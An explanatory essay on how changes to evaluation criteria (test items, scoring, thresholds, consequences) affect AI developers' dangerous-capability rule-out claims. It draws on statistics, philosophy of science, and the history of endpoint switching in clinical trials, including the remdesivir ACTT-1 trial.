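# Retroactive and Prospective Changes to Evaluation Criteria in AI Safety Claims

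## What a safety claim rests on and how its criteria can change

An AI safety claim is a public statement that a model is below a danger threshold, has passed a safety test or has adequate safeguards. The companies that build the most capable models make these claims mostly when they release a model, and most outsiders have to take the underlying tests on trust.

Each safety claim depends on criteria, the choices that turn a model's behaviour into a verdict. These include which questions go into a test, how to score the answers, where to set the threshold, and what to do once a model crosses it. Developers, benchmark authors and leaderboard operators keep revising these choices. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. A revision can change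 what an old claim means, or even reverse the claim, without any change to the model. Some revisions correct mistakes while others protect convenient conclusions, and outsiders can have trouble telling them apart.

### From test item to consequence

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Its staff write 200 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The model answers each question once, and a grading program marks 112 answers correct, a score of 56%. The developer's policy sets a threshold of 60%, at or above which a model may be sold only with extra filters and tighter security. Because the model scored below the threshold, the developer sells it without these safeguards and announces that it lacks the dangerous capability. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it scored below a threshold is called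 a rule-out claim.

A safety claim depends on five linked parts: the test items, the model's output, the score, the comparison with a threshold, and the promised consequence. Someone can change any of these without changing the model.

| Link | Original choice | New choice | Result for the same model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test items | 200 questions | Reviewers strike 20 ambiguous questions, of which the model had 2 right | 110 of 180, or 61%: over the threshold |
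| Model output | One attempt per question | Five attempts, and the best one counts | Say 130 of 200, or 65%: over |
| Score | Right or wrong | Half credit for 16 partly correct answers | 120 of 200, or 60%: over |
| Threshold | 60% | 55% | Still 56%, now over |
| Consequence | Filters and security before release | A written review within 90 days of release | Still under, but a later model at 70% could go on sale without filters |

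The first four changes happen to push the model over the threshold, but a developer whose model scored 61% could make the same kinds of changes in reverse to bring it under. Each change can also be defended. Allowing five attempts, for example, is reasonable because a real attacker can also ask five times. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tells testers to approximate the full ability that an attacker could extract, with the strongest settings, almost no refusals and the best available supporting software. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. By that standard, the original 56% was the poorer measurement.

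The last row is easy to overlook. If the consequence changes, "the model is below the threshold" is still true, but readers can infer much less from it about how the developer will treat a model above the threshold.

In practice, developers use human judgement to get from test scores to a decision. Before a release covered by its framework, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a level of performance chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for deeper evaluation, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed the threshold, the committee also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient,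 and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

The indicative threshold is a number, while the capability threshold is a description in words. For biology, the lower of OpenAI's two capability levels, called High, is the ability to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. No score defines what counts as meaningful, so a committee could become stricter or more lenient without editing any document. Such a change would be harder to spot than one anywhere else in the chain.

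OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, within days in August 2026, internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could no longer rule out a Critical capability for cyberattacks. Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two capability levels. In those same days, the company tightened security and paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. OpenAI did not announce that Astra had reached the Critical level, which would take more evidence to establish than being unable to rule it out.

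### Where developers and others write the criteria down

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. University researchers, nonprofits and AI companies all write them. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers had published since 2022. Developers can therefore choose among many scores to report. Many tests of dangerous capability are benchmarks too, although developers often keep the questions private.

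A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their scores. The benchmark's creators, a company or an independent group may run it. One benchmark can have several leaderboards, and Akhtar and colleagues report that these often differ in set-up and scoring, for example in the instructions given to an AI model that acts as judge. So a model can have different scores on what is nominally the same test.

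A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model at release, including the tests it ran, their results and the model's safeguards. The term overlaps with "model card", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as a document with useful information about a model, such as its purpose, training data, benchmark performance or safety features. The developer writes the card and can leave things out. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, but reserves the right to redact or summarise them.

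Most rule-out claims reach the public through system cards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents dated one day apart in November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the company's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amended share prospectus the next day, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold had been met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about the direction of Anthropic's research, but someone who read only the card would have come away with a very different picture.

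A safety framework is a developer's published policy that calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a specified level of dangerous ability. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced a framework by late 2025. Many of the measures are voluntary, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

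The company bound by a framework also writes it and approves its amendments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company promises to publish each new version by its effective date and to record the differences, but this does not prevent the people drafting a change from knowing how the current models are scoring.

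### Reach and knowledge

People who object to a "retroactive" change may have either of two complaints in mind.

A change to an evaluation criterion is prospective if the new criterion applies only to future tests and decisions, and retroactive if it applies to results already obtained or claims already made.

The other complaint is about knowledge. A change is result-informed if the people making it know, or can guess, which verdict it will produce, and result-blind if they do not know the results it will affect. Reach and knowledge vary independently, so there are four combinations, all of which can be illustrated with the developer who has the 200 questions and the 60% threshold.

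| | Result-blind | Result-informed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Prospective** | Before training of the next model begins, the developer publishes a harder test and a threshold for it. | The next model scores 63% in a trial run. A week before the release decision, the developer raises the threshold to 70% for all future releases. |
| **Retroactive** | A biologist who has seen no model's answers corrects the answer key, and the developer re-scores every model. | An outside laboratory gets 65% out of the released model. The developer raises the threshold to 70% and maintains that its original claim still holds. |

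The biologist's correction applies to past results, and it is sound because the right answer does not depend on which model benefits and the developer uses the new key for every model. This is re-scoring, which applies a new scoring rule to stored outputs without running the model again. Old verdicts may rightly change as a result.

People often discover errors in an answer key when a strong model disagrees with it. If the developer then rechecks only the questions its model was marked wrong on, corrections can raise the model's score but not lower it. This bias makes the model look better on an ordinary benchmark. On a test for dangerous abilities, a high score is unwelcome, so the developer may be tempted to recheck only the answers marked right. Rechecking the whole key removes the bias in both cases, even if the person doing it knows all the scores.

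By contrast, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% just before a release decision is formally prospective, because it changes no old result and takes effect before every decision it governs. But the developer already knew the 63% result when it raised the threshold. Someone who knows the results can choose a criterion that gives the verdict they want, which makes wrong verdicts more likely regardless of when the criterion takes effect.

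Knowledge of the results also comes in degrees, and AI developers find it hard to set criteria without any. They test models during training, and the scores of the last few models give them a fair idea of how the next will score. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. An update at that point would be prospective, but OpenAI would very probably already have the scores of nearly Critical models.

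Result-informed changes can still be justified. If the outside laboratory's 65% figure had led the developer to withdraw its claim and adopt five attempts as the new standard, the change would have been retroactive and result-informed, but hard to fault. It would also have gone against the developer's interest, which is some reason to believe the developer's explanation for it.

### Why criteria have to change

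Forbidding any change to criteria would avoid all these suspicions, but it would also preserve every mistake, and mistakes are common. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and found documented quality problems in 40, including wrong answers in the key, ambiguous questions, unstable test set-ups and contamination, meaning that test questions had ended up in models' training data.

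Saturation is another reason. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar and colleagues turn part of this into a number. They take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here n is the number of test items. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the top scores divided by the uncertainty. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to the uncertainty and near 0 when it is large. On a 400-item test, top scores of 95% and 93% give an uncertainty of about 7.5 points, an R of 0.27 and an index of 0.93, which counts as very high saturation. Scores of 80% and 60% give an index of 0.14.

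By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, though the result is probably only precise enough to say "about half." The count depends on the formula. The study divides by √n rather than the textbook n so that very large tests do not dominate. Dividing by n instead left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same one of the study's five saturation bands, although their order changed little. The index also measures only how tightly the top models cluster, so five models stuck at 30% would get a high value too. The study calls this stagnation when distinguishing it from saturation.

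Developers respond to saturation by moving to harder tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU and that recent reports on such models often omit the benchmark. The study also cautions that developers may drop a benchmark because of cost or because the score would look bad, and that readers can't tell the reason from a missing score alone.

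Saturation damages rule-out claims more than it damages rankings. A model that scores near the maximum on a test of dangerous capability is above any threshold that anyone would plausibly have set on that test. The developer must then either accept that the model may have the capability or find a harder test on which it still falls short. The harder test may well be better, but a developer that wanted to keep saying the model was safe would also choose it. In a February 2026 note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

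Finally, a test can be accurate and unsaturated and still measure the wrong thing, because its writers misjudged how the harm would happen. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in May 2026, when it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm and how. If experts learn, for example, that an attacker's main obstacle is laboratory skill rather than book knowledge, a threshold based on written questions needs replacing. This kind of change is the hardest for outsiders to check. They can find a wrong answer in a key and compute saturation from published scores, but the evidence about a threat is often secret, and the company whose model is being tested holds much of it.

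## Why the timing of a change affects the evidence

A clinical trial judges a treatment by an outcome called an endpoint, such as survival after a year. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk (α = 0.05) of a false positive on any one endpoint, meaning that a useless drug seems to work by luck. Most trials measure several endpoints, and the risk grows quickly if researchers can choose which one counts after seeing all the results.

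For a useless drug, the chance that one endpoint correctly shows no effect is 1 − α. If luck affects k endpoints independently, the chance that all of them show no effect is (1 − α)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore:

1 − (1 − α)^k

With five endpoints at α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. It is about 10% with two endpoints and 64% with 20. The US Food and Drug Administration also gives the 10% figure, in guidance quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Real endpoints overlap, because a patient who lives longer also tends to feel better, so the true risk usually lies between 5% and the figure from the formula.

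Researchers who name their main endpoint before the trial keep the risk of a false positive at 5%, however many other endpoints they measure. They can also test all five endpoints at a stricter threshold. With α = 0.01 for each, the combined risk is 4.9%. But if they wait for the results and report the best of the five as though they had measured nothing else, they report a 5% risk when the real one is up to 23%.

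### When the developer wants a low score

Unlike a drug company, which hopes to find an effect, a developer making a rule-out claim hopes to find none, so the mistake to worry about is clearing a dangerous model.

Suppose a developer sets its danger threshold at the ability to solve 50% of a large class of hacking tasks. Its new model can solve 60%, but nobody knows this, and the developer has time to run only 20 randomly chosen tasks. The obvious bar is ten solved tasks, below which the developer will declare the model under the threshold. The chance that the model solves exactly x tasks is C(20, x) × 0.6^x × 0.4^(20−x), where C(20, x) is the number of ways to choose x tasks out of 20. Adding this up for zero to nine tasks gives a 13% chance that the developer wrongly clears the model.

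| The developer clears the model if it solves | Chance of clearing a model that can solve 60% (wrong) | Chance of clearing a model that can solve 40% (right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 10 | 13% | 76% |
| Fewer than 11 | 24% | 87% |
| Fewer than 12 | 40% | 94% |
| Fewer than 13 | 58% | 98% |

The last column shows why someone might want a more lenient bar. With a bar of 10, the developer raises a false alarm about a quarter of the time on a model that can solve only 40% of the tasks. A bar of 12 cuts this to 6%, so someone could argue for the higher bar in good faith.

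Now suppose the developer announces a bar of ten and the model solves 11 tasks. Staff look at the tasks again, decide that they were easier than real attacks, and raise the bar to 12. If they would have done the same after a score of ten, then any score below 12 would have passed. The developer was therefore using the lenient test from the start, with a 40% risk of error, while its published rule implies 13%. More generally, if a developer would accept any of several bars once it knows the score, the real test is the highest of them, because the model passes whenever it scores below that one. That bar may not appear in any document, because a score of eight would have passed the original bar and given staff no reason to raise it.

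Running more tasks reduces the effect of luck, but it can't make up for a bar that moves as far as the model's true ability. With 500 tasks and a bar fixed at 50%, the risk of clearing the 60% model falls to a few in a million. If the bar can move up to 60%, the risk is about 48%, because the model will score slightly under 60% nearly half the time.

Choosing which test counts has a similar effect. Suppose the developer runs five separate 20-task tests, each with a bar of ten. If one pass is enough, the developer wrongly clears the 60% model 49% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.1275)⁵). If the model has to pass all five, this happens about three times in 100,000. Both figures are extreme because they assume the tests are independent, and several tests of one model won't be fully independent. The gap between the two rules is still very large, and the error rate of a committee that weighs several tests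 by judgement, as OpenAI's does, falls somewhere between them.

Non-inferiority trials in medicine test a claim closely related to the rule-out claim, that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept, and the trial succeeds if the whole plausible range for the difference stays within it. If that range runs from 4 points worse to 1 point better, the trial fails with a margin of 3 but succeeds with a margin of 5. The European medicines regulator's *Points to Consider on Switching Between Superiority and Non-Inferiority* (EMEA, 2000) warns that someone who picks the margin after inspecting the data can always find one that works, "however well intentioned the researcher may be". Its draft replacement, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025),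 strongly discourages late changes to the margin because researchers can hardly prove that the data did not drive them. It also rejects setting a margin simply because a trial of affordable size could meet it, and researchers in that position should admit that they cannot show what they hoped to.

The same draft explains why careless testing is more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial. An insensitive test makes the two drugs look alike, which is the result the company wants, whereas in an ordinary trial it does not make a useless drug more likely to look effective. Tests of dangerous capabilities share this weakness, because broken software or too little effort to bring out a model's abilities lowers its score. A late change in how testers run the model can therefore make it pass, just as raising the threshold can.

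### What a result-blind change preserves

Suppose instead that staff raise the bar from 10 to 12 before anyone has run the model, and without knowing how it will do. The test becomes worse at catching dangerous models, but 40% is now its true error rate, and anyone who knows the bar can calculate it, because the choice of bar cannot depend on the model's luck on the test. A result-blind change can still be a bad one, but it doesn't make the new test less reliable than it appears.

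Staff can lose this blindness without seeing the final score. Suppose they can forecast the next model's true ability and always set the bar two tasks above the number they expect it to solve. For a model that can solve 40% of the tasks, they expect eight and set the bar at ten. For one that can solve 60%, they expect 12 and set the bar at 14. The weaker model passes 76% of the time and the stronger one 75%. In both cases staff set the bar before the test, and a reader who knew the bar could work out its error rate. But a reader who hears only that the model passed learns almost nothing about whether it is dangerous, since dangerous models pass about as often as safe ones.

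Partial results can also influence the choice of criteria. Trial staff sometimes recalculate, partway through, how many patients they need, using pooled data that do not show who received which drug. The European Medicines Agency warns that even this could substantially raise the risk of a false conclusion in non-inferiority trials, and advises against it unless special statistical methods control that risk. A developer that tries five of its 20 tasks on a nearly finished model before setting the pass threshold has seen much more than trial staff see in pooled data.

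### Whether timing matters in itself

So far we have judged a verdict by how often the procedure behind it goes wrong. Many philosophers and statisticians reject that approach because they think evidence depends on the data and the hypothesis, not on when somebody thought of the hypothesis.

In philosophy, the problem of prediction versus accommodation is whether a result supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to the 19th century, when William Whewell gave successful predictions special weight and John Stuart Mill thought they impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent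 reason for it, and that this reason strengthens the hypothesis regardless of when it was proposed.

An example from the philosopher Colin Howson supports Keynes. Someone draws tickets from an urn many times, replacing each one, finds that 30% are black, and concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. This hypothesis is well supported even though it was based on the data. Patrick Maher, another philosopher, gives an example that seems to count against Keynes. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the 100th. Another predicts all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's last prediction more. Maher's explanation is that this person probably has a reliable method, so even here the timing matters as a sign of the method's reliability.

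Overfitting is the central issue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004). A theory is overfitted when it matches the random noise in the data as well as the pattern. Hitchcock and Sober imagine Annie, who has all the data before she proposes a theory, and Penny, who has only some of the data and predicts the rest. If outsiders can see both theories and score them for fit and simplicity, it makes no difference who predicted what. If outsiders don't know the theories, or don't know how Penny and Annie arrived at them, Penny's successful predictions can be a reason to trust her theory more.

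Someone who sees only a developer's verdict is in much the same position as those uninformed outsiders. With the full results for all 20 tasks, this reader could apply a bar of ten and ignore what the developer did, provided the developer did not also choose which 20 tasks to report. Without those results, the reader has to guess how the developer arrived at "passed", and the date of the bar is one of the few clues, which is also why lying about the date is wrong. *State of the field*, a 2013 review by Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted a result that she already had, and quotes the view that such a lie is akin to fabricating results.

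Setting a criterion before testing can also mislead. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that scientists who fitted a theory to their data are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated the data than scientists who predicted it. Similarly, a developer that can still change its criterion has little reason to tamper with the score. Once the developer has publicly committed to a criterion, the easiest way to pass is to test the model badly. A criterion set early is therefore reassuring only if readers also have grounds to believe that the testing was thorough.

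### Severity and forking paths

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, proposes a standard that does not refer to dates. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have gone worse for the claim if it were false. She calls that probability the severity with which the claim has passed.

Suppose the model in the example solves nine tasks. A model that could solve 60% would have solved more than nine 87% of the time, so the claim "this model cannot solve 60%" has passed a fairly severe test. But the developer wants to claim that the model is below 50%, and a model right at 50% would have solved more than nine only 59% of the time. To support that claim with a severity above 95%, the developer would need a score of five or lower. The obvious bar of ten was therefore weak even before anyone moved it, and moving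 it weakens the test further. If the developer would have accepted any score up to 11, a model that could solve 60% would score too high to pass only 60% of the time, instead of 87%.

Severity also explains why some late changes do no harm. *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) argues that using the same data twice is not a fault in itself, and that what matters is the severity of the test. Mayo's best-known case is the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers tested Einstein's general theory of relativity by measuring how far the sun bent starlight. They discarded one set of photographs that seemed to contradict the theory, because they believed the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. They knew this would help Einstein's theory, but Mayo argues that the evidence of damage justified it. The philosopher Robert Hudson disagrees, and argues that there were legitimate reasons to doubt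 the explanation. AI developers face a similar choice when they discard a test run because the software crashed. It would help to know whether they also check for crashes when the score is favorable.

A reader who sees only the verdict can't tell how severe the test was, because that depends on which passing thresholds the developer would have accepted. Mayo treats this as a defect in itself, since her definition of a "biasing selection effect" includes choosing a test criterion in a way that makes severity impossible to assess. By her standard, an unexplained pass is little evidence that the model is safe, though it isn't evidence of danger either.

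Developers can end up in this position without meaning to. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish researchers who try many analyses and report the best one from researchers who run a single sensible analysis but would have run a different, equally sensible one if the data had come out differently. The second practice also raises the probability of error, but Gelman and Loken think it is common and that researchers rarely notice it because they ran only one analysis.

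One of Gelman and Loken's cases is a lot like striking ambiguous questions from an AI test. A study had linked men's upper-body strength, in combination with their social status, to their views on redistributing wealth. Among the American subjects, the effect was not statistically significant until the researchers dropped two survey items that had proved unreliable in the United States. Gelman and Loken grant that this decision may have made perfect sense, but they object that it depended on the data, so nobody can take the resulting significance level at face value.

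Even a log of every change would leave out some of what readers need to know. The American Statistical Association had said that readers need to know how many analyses the researchers ran, and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, replies that readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run on different data. For a safety claim, the equivalent is a change that the developer would have made after a worse score, which no changelog records. Gelman and Loken admit that criticising people for analyses they never ran may seem unfair. This is a difficulty for an honest developer, which cannot prove afterwards that it would have kept the same criteria and can only commit to them publicly beforehand.

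### The reply from the likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence that data provide about two hypotheses lies in how probable the data are under each. For example, if the hypotheses are that a model can solve 40% of tasks and that it can solve 60%, a score of nine out of 20 is 2.25 times as probable under the first, and a score of 11 is 2.25 times as probable under the second. Neither calculation uses the threshold or the date it was chosen.

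Defenders of the principle apply it even to researchers who keep collecting data until they like the result. Mayo quotes a 1963 article by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, who accepted that such a researcher can be certain of eventually rejecting a true hypothesis. They still held that the data mean exactly what they would have meant with a sample size fixed in advance. Mayo thinks this exposes a flaw in the principle, because it lets researchers raise their chance of error without the evidence seeming any weaker.

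The 20-task example shows the strength of both positions. Suppose the developer can keep adding tasks after the 20th and stop as soon as the model has solved fewer than half. Its risk of clearing the 60% model rises from 13% to 29%, which is Mayo's point. But when a run ends this way after extra tasks, the model has failed exactly one more task than it has solved. That record is only 1.5 times as probable for a 40% model as for a 60% model, so it would not reassure a reader much, whatever the developer announced.

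Mayo also objects that people who choose their hypothesis afterwards can always find one that fits better, such as the hypothesis that things had to turn out exactly as they did. That isn't possible when only 40% and 60% are being compared. But the developer might change the danger threshold itself. Say the model solves 11 tasks and the developer announces that the real danger begins at 70%. The data do support the claim that the model is below 70%, no matter when the developer thought of that number, because a model at 70% would have solved more than 11 tasks 89% of the time. Readers should doubt whether danger really begins at 70%, which the test results can't settle. The EMEA took a similar view of non-inferiority margins. It saw no multiple-comparisons problem as such in switching a trial's aim to non-inferiority, but it saw serious difficulty in justifying a margin afterwards.

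Under the likelihood principle, the bar matters again for a reader who has only the verdict. This reader's only data is the word "passed", and the probability of that word under each hypothesis depends on the developer's whole procedure, including any bar it would have moved to. Suppose the reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be a 40% model or a 60% model. If the bar was fixed at ten, a pass lowers the chance that it is the dangerous 60% model from 50% to 14%. If the bar could have moved to 12, the chance falls only to 30%. A reader who thinks either kind of developer is equally likely to have written the claim ends up at 24%. A developer that would never have moved its bar, but can't show this, therefore gets less credit for the pass than it deserves.

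## Endpoint switching in clinical trials

Medical researchers have argued for decades about changes to trial criteria, and they have been able to measure how often these changes happen because investigators record their plans. Before a trial starts, the investigators write a protocol, a detailed plan that an ethics committee reviews, and enter a summary in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Both should name the primary endpoint, which is the basis for the trial's main conclusion and usually determines how many patients the trial needs. Secondary endpoints cover other effects. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), leading medical journals began in 2005 to require advance registration before they would consider a trial.

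A trial protocol can name an endpoint without specifying how to calculate it. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, gives the example of a 24-week drug trial whose protocol lists "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells. This could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, a doubling, or a rise of at least 50 cells. Investigators who don't specify which can calculate all four and report the best one without departing from their plan. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, checked 538 outcomes that investigators had registered in advance and found that only 13% were completely defined.

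Endpoint switching means publishing a trial with different endpoints from those in the original plan. Investigators may promote a secondary endpoint to primary, demote or omit the primary one, or introduce a new one. They may also keep an endpoint's name but change its time point or cut-off, which can matter just as much. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which is 1 when two treatments do equally well, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. The difference between treatments was highly significant under some definitions but could easily have been chance under others.

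### How often investigators switch

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the published results of 102 trials with their full protocols, including amendments, which outsiders rarely see. Danish ethics committees had approved the protocols in 1994 and 1995. Only 82 trials had an identifiable primary endpoint, and in 51 of these (62%) the investigators had changed, added or dropped one. They had demoted a primary endpoint in 26 trials, omitted one in 20, promoted a lesser endpoint to primary in 12 and introduced a new one in 11. None of the articles acknowledged an amendment.

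These switches favoured statistically significant results in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, while in the other 21 the direction was mixed or unclear. Chan and colleagues found clearer bias across all the outcomes that measured a treatment's benefits. The odds that articles fully reported such an outcome were 2.4 times as high if it was significant. For example, the odds would differ by this much if articles fully reported 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the rest. When the researchers asked the trial investigators about unreported outcomes, 42 of the 49 who replied denied having any, although their protocols showed otherwise.

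Registration let people without access to confidential protocols make such comparisons. A 2009 study by Mathieu and colleagues, summarised by Prieto and colleagues, found that the published primary endpoint differed from the registered one in 46 of 147 adequately registered trials (31%). Mathieu's team could determine the direction of the discrepancy in only 23 of the 46, but it favoured significant results in 19 of those. This is stronger evidence of bias than Chan's 16 against 14, though it comes from a small number of trials.

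*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% of the studies had a primary endpoint discrepancy. The share showed no clear trend by year of publication, so the problem does not seem to have faded. The share varied so much between articles that a new one could plausibly report anything from 10% to 68%. Many of the articles did not record whether investigators had disclosed their changes, so the pooled figure includes some disclosed changes.

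Investigators can also edit a registry entry during a trial, and a reader who looks only at the latest version will miss the change. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined the registry histories of randomised trials at German university hospitals. In a sample of 292 trials, they found some change to a primary endpoint in 55% and a major change, such as adding or dropping an endpoint, in 23%. In 14% of the trials, the article matched the latest registry entry, and only the older versions showed the change. Only two of the 161 articles on trials with changes mentioned the changes.

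The newest estimate comes from *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026), which compared the first and latest registry versions of 54 trials. Of these, 26 (48%) had added, removed, reclassified or substantially redefined a primary endpoint. Of the 51 trials with any substantive change to an outcome, only three disclosed it in the article. The sample is small, and in over a third of the changed trials the edits came after publication, too late to affect the article. Some edits were probably meant to clarify vague entries. The 48% is therefore hard to compare with Chan's 62%, but the lack of disclosure is similar.

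### How journals answered corrections

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether journals would correct undisclosed outcome switches once someone pointed them out. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that requires authors to declare and explain any change to outcomes. The team accepted any switch that the article declared, but 58 trials still had discrepancies, and articles contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes. The team wrote to the journal about each trial with discrepancies.

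| Journal | Primary endpoints correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 25% | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary endpoints but published none of the letters. Its editors replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. The editors also said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, but the journal's trial reports included an average of 2.9 undeclared new outcomes each.

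Editors at *Annals* made a more serious objection. They argued that nobody can design a perfect trial in advance, that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". The COMPare team answered that CONSORT allows changes as long as authors declare them, and that it had used registry entries only where no pre-trial protocol was public. This was the case for 38 of the 67 trials, so the quality of the registries mattered a good deal. The editors were right that registries could be unreliable, since the team found three different lists of outcomes for one trial in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. But such discrepancies give readers even more reason to want to know which list the article followed.

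### A change made without the results

ACTT-1, sponsored by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), tested the antiviral drug remdesivir in adults in hospital with covid-19. Recruitment began in February 2020, when doctors knew little about the disease. The original primary endpoint was each patient's condition on day 15, on a scale whose worst category was death. According to *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues, 2025), data from outside the trial then suggested that the illness could last longer than expected. The original endpoint would have counted a patient who recovered on day 20 as still ill, even if the drug had helped.

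On 22 March, the trial's statisticians proposed switching the endpoint to time to recovery. MDedge's *Outcomes Research in Review* reports that 72 patients had enrolled by then and that the statisticians did not know who was receiving remdesivir or how any patient had fared. The change was approved on 2 April, and the trial eventually enrolled 1,062 patients. The independent data monitoring board did not review the interim results until 27 April.

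Outsiders have to take the statisticians' ignorance partly on trust, and someone who works at NIAID co-wrote the 2025 account. But the trial's design makes their ignorance believable, because neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving the placebo, and only patients who had enrolled in roughly the first two weeks could have reached day 15.

The poor disclosure of the switch was a bigger problem than the decision to switch. The investigators updated the public registry on 16 April, but The BMJ's *Remdesivir in the plague year* (2020) notes that neither the drug's maker, Gilead, nor the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mentioned the change when they announced the results on 29 April. The NIH announcement simply called time to recovery the primary endpoint. People on social media noticed the switch by comparing versions of the registry entry, according to the Association of Health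 Care Journalists' *Fauci's announcement of remdesivir trial findings leaves out crucial detail* (2020). A change made less than two weeks before good news looked suspicious to anyone who learned of it that way.

The BMJ article also noted that the original scale gave weight to the worst outcomes, including death, while the new endpoint recorded only recovery. This difference matters even if the statisticians were fully blinded. In the preliminary results, 8% of patients on remdesivir had died, compared with 11% on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. A headline about faster recovery could easily lead readers to think the drug had been shown to save lives.

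The investigators kept the old endpoint as a secondary one, so readers could see that the switch had not turned a failure into a success. *Remdesivir in COVID-19* reports a final median recovery time of 10 days on remdesivir and 15 on placebo. On the severity scale, the old endpoint, patients on the drug had 1.5 times the odds of improvement.

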